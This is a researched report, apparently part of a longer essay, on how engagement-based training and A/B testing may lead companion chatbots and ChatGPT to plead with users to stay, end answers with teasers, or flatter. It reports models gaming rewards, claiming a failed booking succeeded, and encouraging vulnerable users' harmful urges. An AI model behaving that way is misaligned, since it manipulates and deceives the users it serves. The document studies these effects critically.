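The best check is for a provider to search its logs for real farewells, score a random sample of the replies by the same rules, and compare the results with those from the scripted goodbyes. Outsiders could do this on a smaller scale with chats that users donate. If 20% of real goodbyes but only 2% of scripted ones drew a reply pleading with the user to stay, the scripted result would be of little use, whether the model had detected the test or the scenarios didn't resemble what users write.

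## Training and selecting models on usage

If a company scores each reply by whether the user writes again, a reply that lets the user leave always scores badly, so training favours replies that keep the user in the conversation. A few companies have described such methods in enough detail to follow each step, but hardly anyone has measured how they affect farewells.

### Why the last reply always fails

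The most useful account is *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), from Chai Research, the company behind the companion app Chai. The researchers wanted to train a reward model without paying people to rate tens of thousands of replies, so they took their labels from the app's logs. In the simplest version, a reply is labelled 1 ("engaging") if the user sent another message after it, and 0 if not.

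Suppose someone asks a character for help choosing a film. The character's fourth reply names one they like, and they write "perfect, goodnight". The character answers "Enjoy it!" and the user leaves. The first four replies are labelled 1 because the user wrote back after each, and the fifth is labelled 0 because they didn't. The last reply in any conversation that ends gets a 0, whether it is a friendly farewell or an insult, because the rule doesn't account for why the user left.

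Irvine and colleagues also tried requiring more than one further message. If a conversation has n replies, and a reply needs K further user messages to count as engaging, then reply number i gets

label = 1 if i ≤ n − K, and 0 if i > n − K

The paper's formula puts reply n − K + 1 in both groups, so for K = 1 the last reply would be both engaging and unengaging. According to the text, K = 1 means the user has to answer, so the last reply is unengaging.

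With K = 2, the labels for the film chat become 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, so the reply that found the film now gets a 0, as does the farewell. If the character had named the right film straight away, the chat would have had only two replies, the recommendation and the farewell, and both would have got a 0. A longer window therefore penalises quick answers as well as good endings. In Chai's trials, K = 2 lengthened conversations more than K = 1 did, while K = 4 and K = 8 brought no further gain.

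The label counts the last replies before a user left as not engaging, whatever the user's reason for leaving. That is correct when the user was bored, but people also leave because they are tired, have what they wanted, or are stopped by the app. Chai limited free users to 70 messages a day, and its conversation lengths spiked at 70.

A reply's label also depends heavily on the length of the conversation it came from. With K = 1, half the replies in a two-reply chat get a 0, compared with one in 200 in a 200-reply chat. Any kind of reply that is common in long conversations is therefore mostly labelled 1. Moore and colleagues found a link between romance and long conversations, so a reward model trained on these labels would probably learn to favour declarations of love, whatever their actual effect.

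### From the label to the reply on the screen

The label exists only after the user has answered or left, so the app needs a forecast. The reward model supplies one for each possible reply:

score = probability that the user writes again, given the conversation so far and this reply

Chai's reward models were versions of GPT-2, a small language model. Each time the user wrote, the chatbot drafted four replies, the reward model scored them, and the app showed the one with the highest score, leaving the chatbot itself unchanged.

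Suppose a user types "gtg", and the logs show that users wrote again after 15% of plain farewells, 40% of replies like "leaving already?" and 70% of replies like "one more thing" (these figures are invented). If the candidates include all three kinds, the app shows "one more thing". That reply may score lower than replies in the middle of a chat, because people who type "gtg" usually do leave, but the app compares it only with other replies to the same goodbye.

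The reward model can only choose a plea if the chatbot has drafted one. If each candidate has a chance q of being a plea, the chance of at least one among four is

1 − (1 − q)⁴

For q = 5%, that is 19% with four candidates and 56% with 16. Irvine and colleagues found that using 16 candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but they stayed with four to save computing costs and time. They had also trained their chatbot on novels, which presumably contain many reluctant partings, because ordinary dialogue data made it bland.

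### Chai's live trials

The abstract reports that the method made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. Both figures are relative to the same app without a reward model. The body of the paper reports a maximum gain in length of 54%, and about 17 percentage points of that came from switching to a different chatbot. The averages also leave out conversations of more than 100 messages, because a few very long ones would make the averages unstable, so they exclude the heaviest use.

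The retention figure comes from a trial that assigned separate groups of new users one of three reward models, or none, for 30 days. One model predicted whether the user would write again. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button to regenerate it, and the third predicted both together.

| What the reward model favoured | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
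|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The second label has no built-in penalty for endings. Few people ask for another version of "goodnight", so a farewell would usually earn a 1. The second label had very little effect on conversation length but raised retention about twice as much as the first label did. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so chance could just about explain that gap, and could easily explain the smaller gap between the second label and the combined one.

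Irvine and colleagues did not report how the characters answered goodbyes, so the claim that their method selected pleas is an inference from the labels. Chai's low rate in the later audit of companion apps gives this inference little support but doesn't refute it. Choosing among four candidates with a reward model that always scored pleas above farewells would raise a chatbot's rate of pleading from 3.6% to 13.5%, the rate the audit found for Chai. The company may also have changed its method in the two years between the study and the audit. Because Irvine and colleagues released their models, an outsider could test the inference by giving the reward model a few hundred goodbyes, each with a plain farewell and a plea, and seeing which reply it scores higher.

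### The same label at Meta

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, studied how such a label affects a chatbot's manner. They used 3.1 million replies by BlenderBot, a research chatbot from Meta, to train a classifier to predict whether the user would answer. The classifier then picked the best of 20 candidate replies. A judge model classified 24.5% of the selected replies as controversial, compared with 17% for the ordinary chatbot, and 12.5% as unfriendly, compared with 9%. People did not prefer the selected replies. Pang and colleagues suggest that some of these replies provoked users into answering. Such answers would resemble the angry messages that some people sent after a plea to stay.

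The selected replies also asked for information more often, in 47.5% of cases against 32.5%. Most of this increase probably has a cause other than a habit of asking questions to keep the chat going, because the share was already 43% when the researchers picked the candidate that the chatbot considered most probable, without using the label. The rise in controversial replies is not explained this way, since picking the most probable candidate gave only 16%. However, the sample seems to have been about 200 replies per version, so chance could produce a rise nearly as large.

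Other labels from the same logs had different effects. Selecting replies likely to draw a joyful answer of at least five words cut the share of controversial replies to 8.5%, and people preferred the selected replies to the ordinary ones.

Meta's product teams have since used a similar signal more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The teams trained a model to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes, and used it to help choose which replies to train on. They decided not to use such predictions as a direct reward for the chatbot because they were too easy to exploit. The main reward came from a model of trained annotators' preferences, but engagement was still the target because the annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were.

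Version 12 is an example of a model exploiting its reward. On real users' conversations, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate. In the live test, however, usage among active users fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a rate above 65% as a warning. Even a company that cares only about usage therefore has a reason not to optimize too hard for such a reward.

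### A/B tests as selection

Daniel Paleka, whose criticism of DarkBench came up earlier, argues that a company may select for usage even if it never trains on it. Software companies give a new version to everyone only if measures such as retention hold up in an A/B test. An update meant to improve medical answers may also accidentally make the model slightly clingier. If only the versions that happen to retain users survive, the model drifts towards retaining users, much as a species evolves through random mutation and selection.

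The argument depends on which measures companies check, and few publish this. Paleka infers from commercial incentives that retention and engagement come first. Nie and colleagues confirm this for Meta's characters. They tested every new version for seven days on two measures, roughly how regularly people used the characters and how much active users used them. Seven of the eight versions released after launch improved on the previous one, by up to 8.8% on the first measure and 19.4% on the second. They also switched training algorithms after a test in which the new one raised the first measure by about 1.5%. None of their reported results concerns goodbyes.

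Paleka himself doubts that testing has played a major role in shaping models so far, because each test gives only a yes or a no, which is about one bit of information. A hundred tests would give at most a hundred bits, while Chai's reward models were trained on millions of labelled replies.

This limits how finely A/B tests can shape a model's wording. The limit matters less when an update already contains a new habit, because one bit of information is enough to choose between a version that ends its answers with teasers and one that doesn't. The effect could also be large enough for a test to detect. In the farewell experiment, the curiosity hook drew about 3.4 more messages than a plain farewell, and roughly 12.8% of companion conversations contain a goodbye. Multiplying the two gives 0.43 extra messages per conversation, or about 4% if users send ten messages on average. That is well above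 the difference that led Meta to change its training algorithm. The estimate assumes that real users react like paid participants, so it may be too high.

This would also require A/B tests to measure usage. Companies can instead ask users which version they like, which selects for approval, as OpenAI's test did before its April 2025 update.

### Training on approval

Training on approval also has problems, though it seems safer than training on usage because a satisfied user can give a thumbs-up and then leave. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model over several rounds. In each round, the model talked to simulated users and then learned from their positive and negative ratings.

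In one setting, the user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to talk the user out of the trip, or to keep asking for details as if the tool hadn't failed. These extra questions are friction, because the user keeps answering them for a booking that has already failed.

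In another setting, users described a harmful urge, and only some of them rewarded encouragement. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else sensible advice. An audit that used only typical users could miss this behaviour. The behaviour may be harder to learn from real conversations, because the researchers had written hints of gullibility or dependence into the vulnerable users' backgrounds. Extra safety training and filtering by a judge model helped in some settings but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and none of the settings was about leaving.

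One experiment with real users instead pushed a model toward ending conversations. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the Meta AI assistant partly to earn Love reactions, the heart emojis that users attach to about one reply in a thousand. The version trained with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them in a live test. But people often give a heart as they close a conversation, and replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely to get one. After training, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model ended its replies with about half as many follow-up questions. In one sample, it responded to a user's greeting by saying that it was nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day.

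If the person choosing a film had given a heart only to the farewell, the labels would have been 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, the reverse of Chai's. Training on these labels can make it harder to continue than to stop, which would give a negative asymmetry in the paired test. Han and colleagues count the goodbyes as a failure and suggest rewarding hearts only on replies that also score well for helpfulness. Nie and colleagues found that thumbs-ups also clustered around final thanks and goodnights, which is one reason they avoided training directly on them.

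Questions that invite another message can also come from training on preferences, without a usage target. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that a chatbot trained only on a preference reward model began to ask several questions in one reply and to offer users options. Its reward kept rising while its score on MindEval, a separate test, first improved and then fell. The same habits appeared when it trained on whole simulated conversations. An offer at the end of a reply is therefore weak evidence that a company trained its model on usage.

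### Charging for extra turns

Developers can also make long conversations costly to the model. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model on simulated conversations with this reward:

reward = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Tokens are the pieces of text that the user has to read and write, and λ sets the penalty for each, so the penalty depends on the amount of text rather than the number of turns. A judge model scores interactivity from 0 to 1, and a higher score raises the reward. A teaser of a dozen words therefore lowers the reward very little through the token penalty and might even raise the interactivity score.

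Yet in a study where 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%, although it asked more questions. Asking about the tone of an essay at the start can prevent a rewrite at the end. A rule against all follow-up questions would lose this benefit.

*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) charges for turns directly. Its cost is a weighted average of three fractions, each between 0 and 1: turns used out of the maximum allowed, user text out of a budget, and assistant text out of a budget. The reward is

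reward = task score − 0.01 × cost

The length penalty cannot exceed 0.01, while the task score runs from 0 to 1, so the penalty mostly breaks ties. If two conversations succeed equally well, the shorter one scores higher, but a question is still worth asking if it improves the task score by more than 0.01. This suits tasks with a clear result, but it would be harder to apply to a chat about a bad day, where somebody would first have to decide what success means.

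*RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, estimates how much to penalize unnecessary steps. It uses people's preferences between pairs of attempts that both completed the same task to fit one penalty for each unnecessary turn and another for each unnecessary tool call, counting only those beyond a reference minimum for the task. Both penalties were positive, even when the calculation allowed negative values. So when both attempts succeed, people on average prefer the one with fewer turns. This may not hold for AI companions, which people use for the conversation itself.

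All three methods apply to work on a task. A penalty for prolonging exits would apply only to turns after a user's first goodbye, so it would not discourage useful questions earlier. It would need an exception for users who may be in danger.

### When session length and retention disagree

The main objection is that companies earn more from people who come back than from people who stay an extra minute, and useful assistants also bring people back. *SERM* (2026) describes a live test of a better relevance model for a search engine. Users reworded their searches slightly less often (0.08%), complained less, and were slightly more likely to be active 14 days later (0.04%). The effects are tiny, but they fit the objection because people needed fewer attempts to find what they wanted and more of them returned. De Freitas and colleagues likewise expected the extra engagement from manipulative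 farewells to be short-lived, but did not test this.

A small example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose a user sends ten messages and says goodbye in every session, and has a fixed chance of coming back after each one. The expected total number of messages is

total = messages per session / (1 − chance of coming back)

The messages after the goodbye in this table come from the farewell experiment, while the chances of coming back are invented.

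| Reply to the goodbye | Messages after the goodbye | Chance of coming back | Expected total messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.23 | 95% | 205 |
| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 94% | 227 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 90% | 109 |

From highest to lowest, the order by session length is hook, plea, farewell; by retention, it is farewell, hook, plea; and by total messages, it is hook, farewell, plea. Only a company that measures single sessions would prefer the needy plea to the farewell. A company that measures total messages would prefer the farewell to the hook only if the hook made users quit about a third faster, which here means bringing the chance of coming back below about 93.4%. If real users mind the hook as little as the survey participants did, even a company that looks only at retention would have no reason to remove it.

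In Chai's 30-day trial, the label that lengthened conversations most raised retention least, so the best label depended on which of the two was the objective. Even so, selecting replies purely for keeping the conversation going raised retention by 12% compared with no selection, so any annoyance those replies caused did not drive people away within a month.

In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) followed users of several Chai chatbots for 30 days. A model called Vicuna kept fewer users at first than a mixture of three models, but then lost them more slowly. Developers could therefore choose a chatbot after a test of a few days that they would reject after a much longer one. Lu and colleagues also write that retention may not match what they really care about, and describe the time users spend as their main objective.

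A company might try to avoid the problem by training directly on whether users return, but one reply has very little influence on whether someone comes back next week. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues tried it with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026). They trained a model to forecast 39 things a user might do, such as agreeing, gaining an insight or returning within a certain number of days. They used different combinations of these forecasts to choose among four candidate replies in simulated conversations.

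Selecting for return visits alone raised predicted retention by 0.78 percentage points. Selecting for a mixture of 26 signals, including insight and appreciation, raised it by 1.54 points. Selecting only for replies that users would agree with raised it by 1.47 points, nearly as much as the full mixture, and users wrote shorter messages and disclosed less. Rewarding long user messages lowered predicted retention and increased distress. An objective based on retention might therefore discourage needy pleas but still encourage flattery.

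These comparisons rest on simulated users and a model's predictions of whether they would return. Zhu and colleagues gave only one trained version, based on the 26 signals, to real users, because they considered some of the others unsafe for vulnerable people. In a three-week test with about 6,700 users in each group, that version raised the share who returned on day 7 by 2.6 percentage points, and users also expressed more insight and appreciation. But the mixture of signals counts disengagement against a reply, so it may still contain a mild form of Chai's penalty on endings. The paper does not examine farewells.

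Companies can measure long-run retention well by A/B testing a finished version, but each test yields only about one bit of information. Training on individual replies uses far more information, most of it about what the user does in the next few messages. Companies may therefore be able to use retention data to reject a version that drives people away, while the short-term signals have most of the influence on how the assistant says goodbye.

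## Two episodes in ChatGPT: the April 2025 update and the March 2026 teasers

Twice within a year, ChatGPT users complained about a change in its manner and OpenAI soon reversed it. In April 2025 they complained of flattery, and some OpenAI staff also thought the new version did too much to keep people talking. In March 2026 users complained that answers ended in teasers. OpenAI published an account of what went wrong in the first case, and an outside researcher ran tests on the second, so both cases offer some evidence about where such habits come from.

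### How the April update was approved

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the April update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose among them. The New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI picked a handful of candidates that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried these on some of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

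HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. Users immediately made fun of the flattery. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH.

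OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms most of this but makes the objections sound milder. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly" off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh good numbers against the testers' impressions, and it decided to go with the numbers.

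The claim that HH was eager to prolong conversations comes from employees who spoke to the Times, and it doesn't appear in OpenAI's account. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reports how many follow-up questions HH asked or how it responded when users said goodbye. The episode is therefore much better evidence of how OpenAI approved an update than of how much friction the update added.

### What the thumbs-up signal can explain

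OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals and gives each a weight. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and the other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified version with two signals shows how that can happen:

reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × thumbs score

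Suppose an honest reply has a main score of 0.8 and a thumbs score of 0.5, while a flattering one has 0.6 and 0.9 (the numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its own). If w, the weight on the thumbs score, is 0.2, the honest reply gets a combined score of 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. If w is 0.5, they get 0.65 and 0.75, so training favours the flattering reply. The order flips when w passes one third, even though each reply's main and thumbs scores stay the same.

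The update also changed ChatGPT's memory and added fresher data. OpenAI thinks each change looked beneficial by itself, but the combination may have made the model sycophantic. It published no comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't check how much that signal contributed.

The thumbs signal explains the flattery better than it explains the eagerness to continue. If ChatGPT's users often give a thumbs-up as they sign off, as Meta's did, rewarding thumbs-ups alone might well have made the model say goodbye more often. HH's eagerness could have been a side effect of the praise, since a reply that calls someone's plan brilliant leads naturally to the plan's next step. It could also have come from another part of the update.

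The system prompt was probably not the cause of the sycophancy. Some observers had blamed a line in it about matching the user's "vibe", but OpenAI later said that this line was not the cause (Willison, 2025). Late on the Sunday, OpenAI changed the prompt to tell the model to avoid sycophantic flattery. The change, which OpenAI later called a temporary workaround (Willison, 2025), partly suppressed a behavior that came from training. On Monday, OpenAI began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

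### Did the usage figures decide it?

OpenAI's A/B tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and usage patterns. HH did well on both preference and daily return, and OpenAI attributes the launch to positive signals from the users who tried it. Because the two measures agreed, OpenAI might have chosen HH even without looking at usage. A version that people liked better but came back to less often would be more informative, because OpenAI would have had to choose between the two measures.

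Better memory and fresher data can each make an assistant more useful, so the higher return rate does not show that flattery or clinginess brought people back. Neither account gives the size of the increase or the length of the test.

In its first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This suggests that a longer-term measure would have caught the problem. Daily return sounds like such a measure, but it also favoured HH. If the test lasted only a week or two, it could have shown that people came back while they still enjoyed the praise, but not whether they tired of it after three months.

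OpenAI has tracked ChatGPT usage closely since early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement company to count hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial at first because some colleagues did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, defended it by saying that returning users show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

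That is often true, but people returned more often to HH, a version that OpenAI later said it should not have launched. In a study OpenAI ran with MIT, 981 people used ChatGPT for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that the use harmed them, since lonely people may simply use a chatbot more. But some of the most loyal users on a retention chart may be doing badly.

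The withdrawal was also only partial. OpenAI went back to GG, a version released in late March, because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them.

After the episode, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

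This is a goal for how many people use ChatGPT each day, so longer conversations don't count towards it. A teaser that draws three more messages on Tuesday evening doesn't help meet the goal unless the person also comes back on Wednesday. But a team with this goal has a reason to approve any version that raises daily return, as HH had done six months earlier, regardless of why it does so.

### Teasers in ChatGPT's answers

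The second episode followed the releases of GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026 and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5 March, dates taken mainly from OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. In TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions*, a writer reports that almost every answer after that ended with an attempt to keep him there. He had asked about heart valve replacement and got a full explanation with helpful pictures. ChatGPT then offered to explain what the operation feels like, how risky it is, what the survival rates are, and which famous people have had it ("there are quite a few"). He had been ready to leave, but spent half an hour reading about celebrities.

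Only the offer about celebrities is clearly a teaser. The other three are trailing offers, and the one about risk arguably belonged in the answer. The names he eventually got included Arnold Schwarzenegger, Mick Jagger and Bill Clinton. Listing those three names would have taken about as much space as hinting that there were quite a few.

On 11 March, while others were complaining, PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* (2026) praised ChatGPT for no longer ending replies with follow-up questions. Its writer, relieved by the change after several months away, gave the example of being asked whether to go into more detail on using the networking tool Tailscale with a small home computer. Both writers may have been looking at the same style, because "If you want, I can also explain" is an offer without a question mark. An audit that counted questions would have recorded an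 improvement even if such offers continued.

Users who did nothing got the offers after nearly every answer, and trying to stop them took some effort. The mobile app had a switch for follow-up suggestions, but the website did not, so TechRadar's writer had to find the page for custom instructions and write a rule against the offers. The rule reduced them but didn't eliminate them.

On 16 March OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that "reduces teaser-style phrasing". Its examples were "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". OpenAI did not explain in the announcement where the phrasing came from, or whether it had retrained the model or only changed its instructions, though it labelled a January entry in the same notes as a change to the system prompt. TechRadar's *Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity*, published the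 next day, treats the phrases as a quirk of the latest model.

Advertising is an obvious possible motive for the teasers, but only the timing connects the two. OpenAI had begun testing adverts in ChatGPT on 9 February, for adults in the United States on its Free and Go plans, and more messages can mean more chances to show an advert. If OpenAI had wanted teasers for this reason, however, it would probably not have announced their removal two weeks after the model's release.

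### Runs without a system prompt

*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* argues that training did not teach the models to write teasers. It is a personal post on the forum LessWrong by a researcher who was about to join Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The researcher asked GPT-5-series models "How can I rake my yard?" 450 times without a system prompt. The question had often drawn teasers on the ChatGPT website, but none of these answers contained one.

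The researcher also put 864 general questions to eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, again without a system prompt. A judge model flagged three answers as teasers, but the researcher read them and decided that none of them were. On the website, teasers seemed to have begun in several models at once, and the researcher could still get them there on 16 March but not on 17 March. A change to a shared system prompt would explain all of this.

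The 450 runs are fairly strong evidence that the models did not write teasers unprompted. If the true rate for the yard question were above about 0.7%, the chance of getting 450 answers without a teaser would have been less than 5%. If several models stopped writing teasers within a day, that also fits, because one edit to their shared instructions is a simpler explanation than several rounds of training finishing at the same time.

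The timing of the teasers' start fits this explanation less well. The researcher dates it to a few days before 17 March, but says this is speculation based on when people complained on X. TechRadar's writer dates it to the model releases of 3 and 5 March. One of the four complaints the researcher links to was posted on 8 February, according to the timestamp encoded in its X post ID. If the teasers arrived with new models, or built up over five weeks, training is a plausible cause again.

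The experiment also lacks the most useful comparison, which is the same models with ChatGPT's own system prompt. The researcher instead compared controlled API runs with informal experience of the website, which differs in more than its prompt. For example, it can draw on saved memories and past chats, and may run a different version of the model. Of the eight models in the larger test, GPT-5.3-chat seems to be the only one that ChatGPT was using when the complaints began, and it produced 126 of the 864 answers. The post doesn't say when the runs took place. If they were after 16 March, and OpenAI had by then updated the model in the API as well, the researcher tested the repaired version.

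Plain offers were common even without a prompt. The table shows how often each model answered the general questions and then offered to do more.

| Model | Answers | Share with an offer | Share with a teaser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 70.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 57.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 126 | 19.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 18.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 16.7% | 0% |
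| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 16.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 6.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 6.3% | 0% |

There are too few answers to distinguish GPT-5.3-chat from the Claude models, but chance can't explain the gap between the two small GPT-5.4 models and the rest. No prompt told those two to make offers, so they had learned to do it in training. The result also depends on what counts as a teaser. OpenAI's list includes "If you want…", which begins many plain offers. By that definition, the models may already have been producing teaser-style phrasing without the prompt, and the prompt may only have made it more enticing.

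A new system prompt and A/B selection could both explain the teasers. If a new prompt set them off, someone still wrote and approved it. The prompt may have included an instruction to offer natural follow-ups that had an effect nobody expected, as the researcher suspects. It may also have won an A/B test. A company can select prompts based on usage, just as it selects models, and one sentence in a prompt is about the size of change that can be A/B tested.

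The quick repair doesn't show what caused the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI reduced the sycophancy within days by using a new prompt, even though training had caused it.

### Telling the causes apart

The researcher concedes that something learned in training may have made the teasers easy to set off. OpenAI could test this by running the same questions on a copy of the model saved before a stage of training and on another saved after it, each with and without the suspect prompt. Suppose these were the shares of answers that ended in a teaser (the figures are invented):

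| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training stage | 0% | 2% |
| After the training stage | 0% | 40% |

An outsider who tested only the finished model would see the rate rise from 0% to 40% and blame the prompt. But the same prompt raised the rate by only 2 points before the training. The effect of the combination is

(40 − 0) − (2 − 0) = 38 points

so training had made the model responsive to an instruction that used to be nearly harmless. If the upper row had read 0% and 40% as well, this stage of training would have played no part. If the lower row had read 40% and 40%, the prompt would have been irrelevant.

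To find out which reward was responsible, OpenAI could take a few hundred complete answers, add a teaser to a copy of each, and see which of its reward signals score the copies higher than the originals. This test takes little work, but it shows only how each signal scores teasers. To measure a signal's effect on the model, OpenAI would have to train two versions that differ only in whether the signal is used in training.

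OpenAI has traced a verbal habit to a reward before. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* attributes the spread to unusually high rewards that the company had unknowingly given to metaphors with creatures in them. Teasers are harder to search for than a single word, but the phrase "If you want" would be a good start.

None of these experiments can show why OpenAI approved a change. Finding out would require the records of the A/B test, including every version compared, its results on each measure, and the rule for choosing. An analyst could then apply the rule again without the usage figures. If a different version won, usage had determined the original choice. With records of many tests, the analyst could also check whether versions with more trailing offers tended to win against others that users rated equally highly.

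Outsiders can do part of this. People have extracted ChatGPT's system prompts before, which let Willison compare the old and new wording in April 2025. Someone with the current prompt could ask the yard question 50 times with it and 50 times without it. If 40% of the answers with the prompt ended in a teaser, the margin of error would be about 14 points, easily small enough to distinguish that rate from one near zero. The prompt from early March would be more informative, if somebody saved a copy.

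### ChatGPT since March 2026

When GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May 2026, OpenAI announced that it "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions", but gave no figures. In *Serious Report*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a high school teacher with a paid plan complains that a large share of GPT-5.6's replies still end with two or three suggestions for what to do next. The teacher had rewritten the custom instructions several times to forbid this, without success, and when the teacher asked ChatGPT how to stop the suggestions, its reply ended with another one.

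The teacher had noticed the same thing in GPT-5.5, and another user described a similar problem that began when an update moved them to that model. Two complaints aren't enough to show how common the suggestions are. The teacher also found "Explore further" options beneath summaries of ChatGPT's memory, so some of the suggestions may come from a separate part of the app rather than from the model. If so, custom instructions wouldn't change them, and tests through the API wouldn't reproduce them.

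According to *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that copies software announcements, OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October and plans to remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary chats on 23 December. GPT-6 Astra did comparatively well in Huang and colleagues' test of social behaviour, but they tested the model without a system prompt, so their result doesn't cover what ChatGPT's users see. No one seems to have published a count of trailing offers on the ChatGPT website for any of these models.

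On 29 October OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on the Free and Go plans and those who use ChatGPT without signing in. The main model didn't change for Plus and Pro subscribers. Free and Go also carry adverts, so one might expect a company guided only by advertising income to do the reverse. But shorter replies also cost less to produce, and the announcement doesn't mention offers or teasers.
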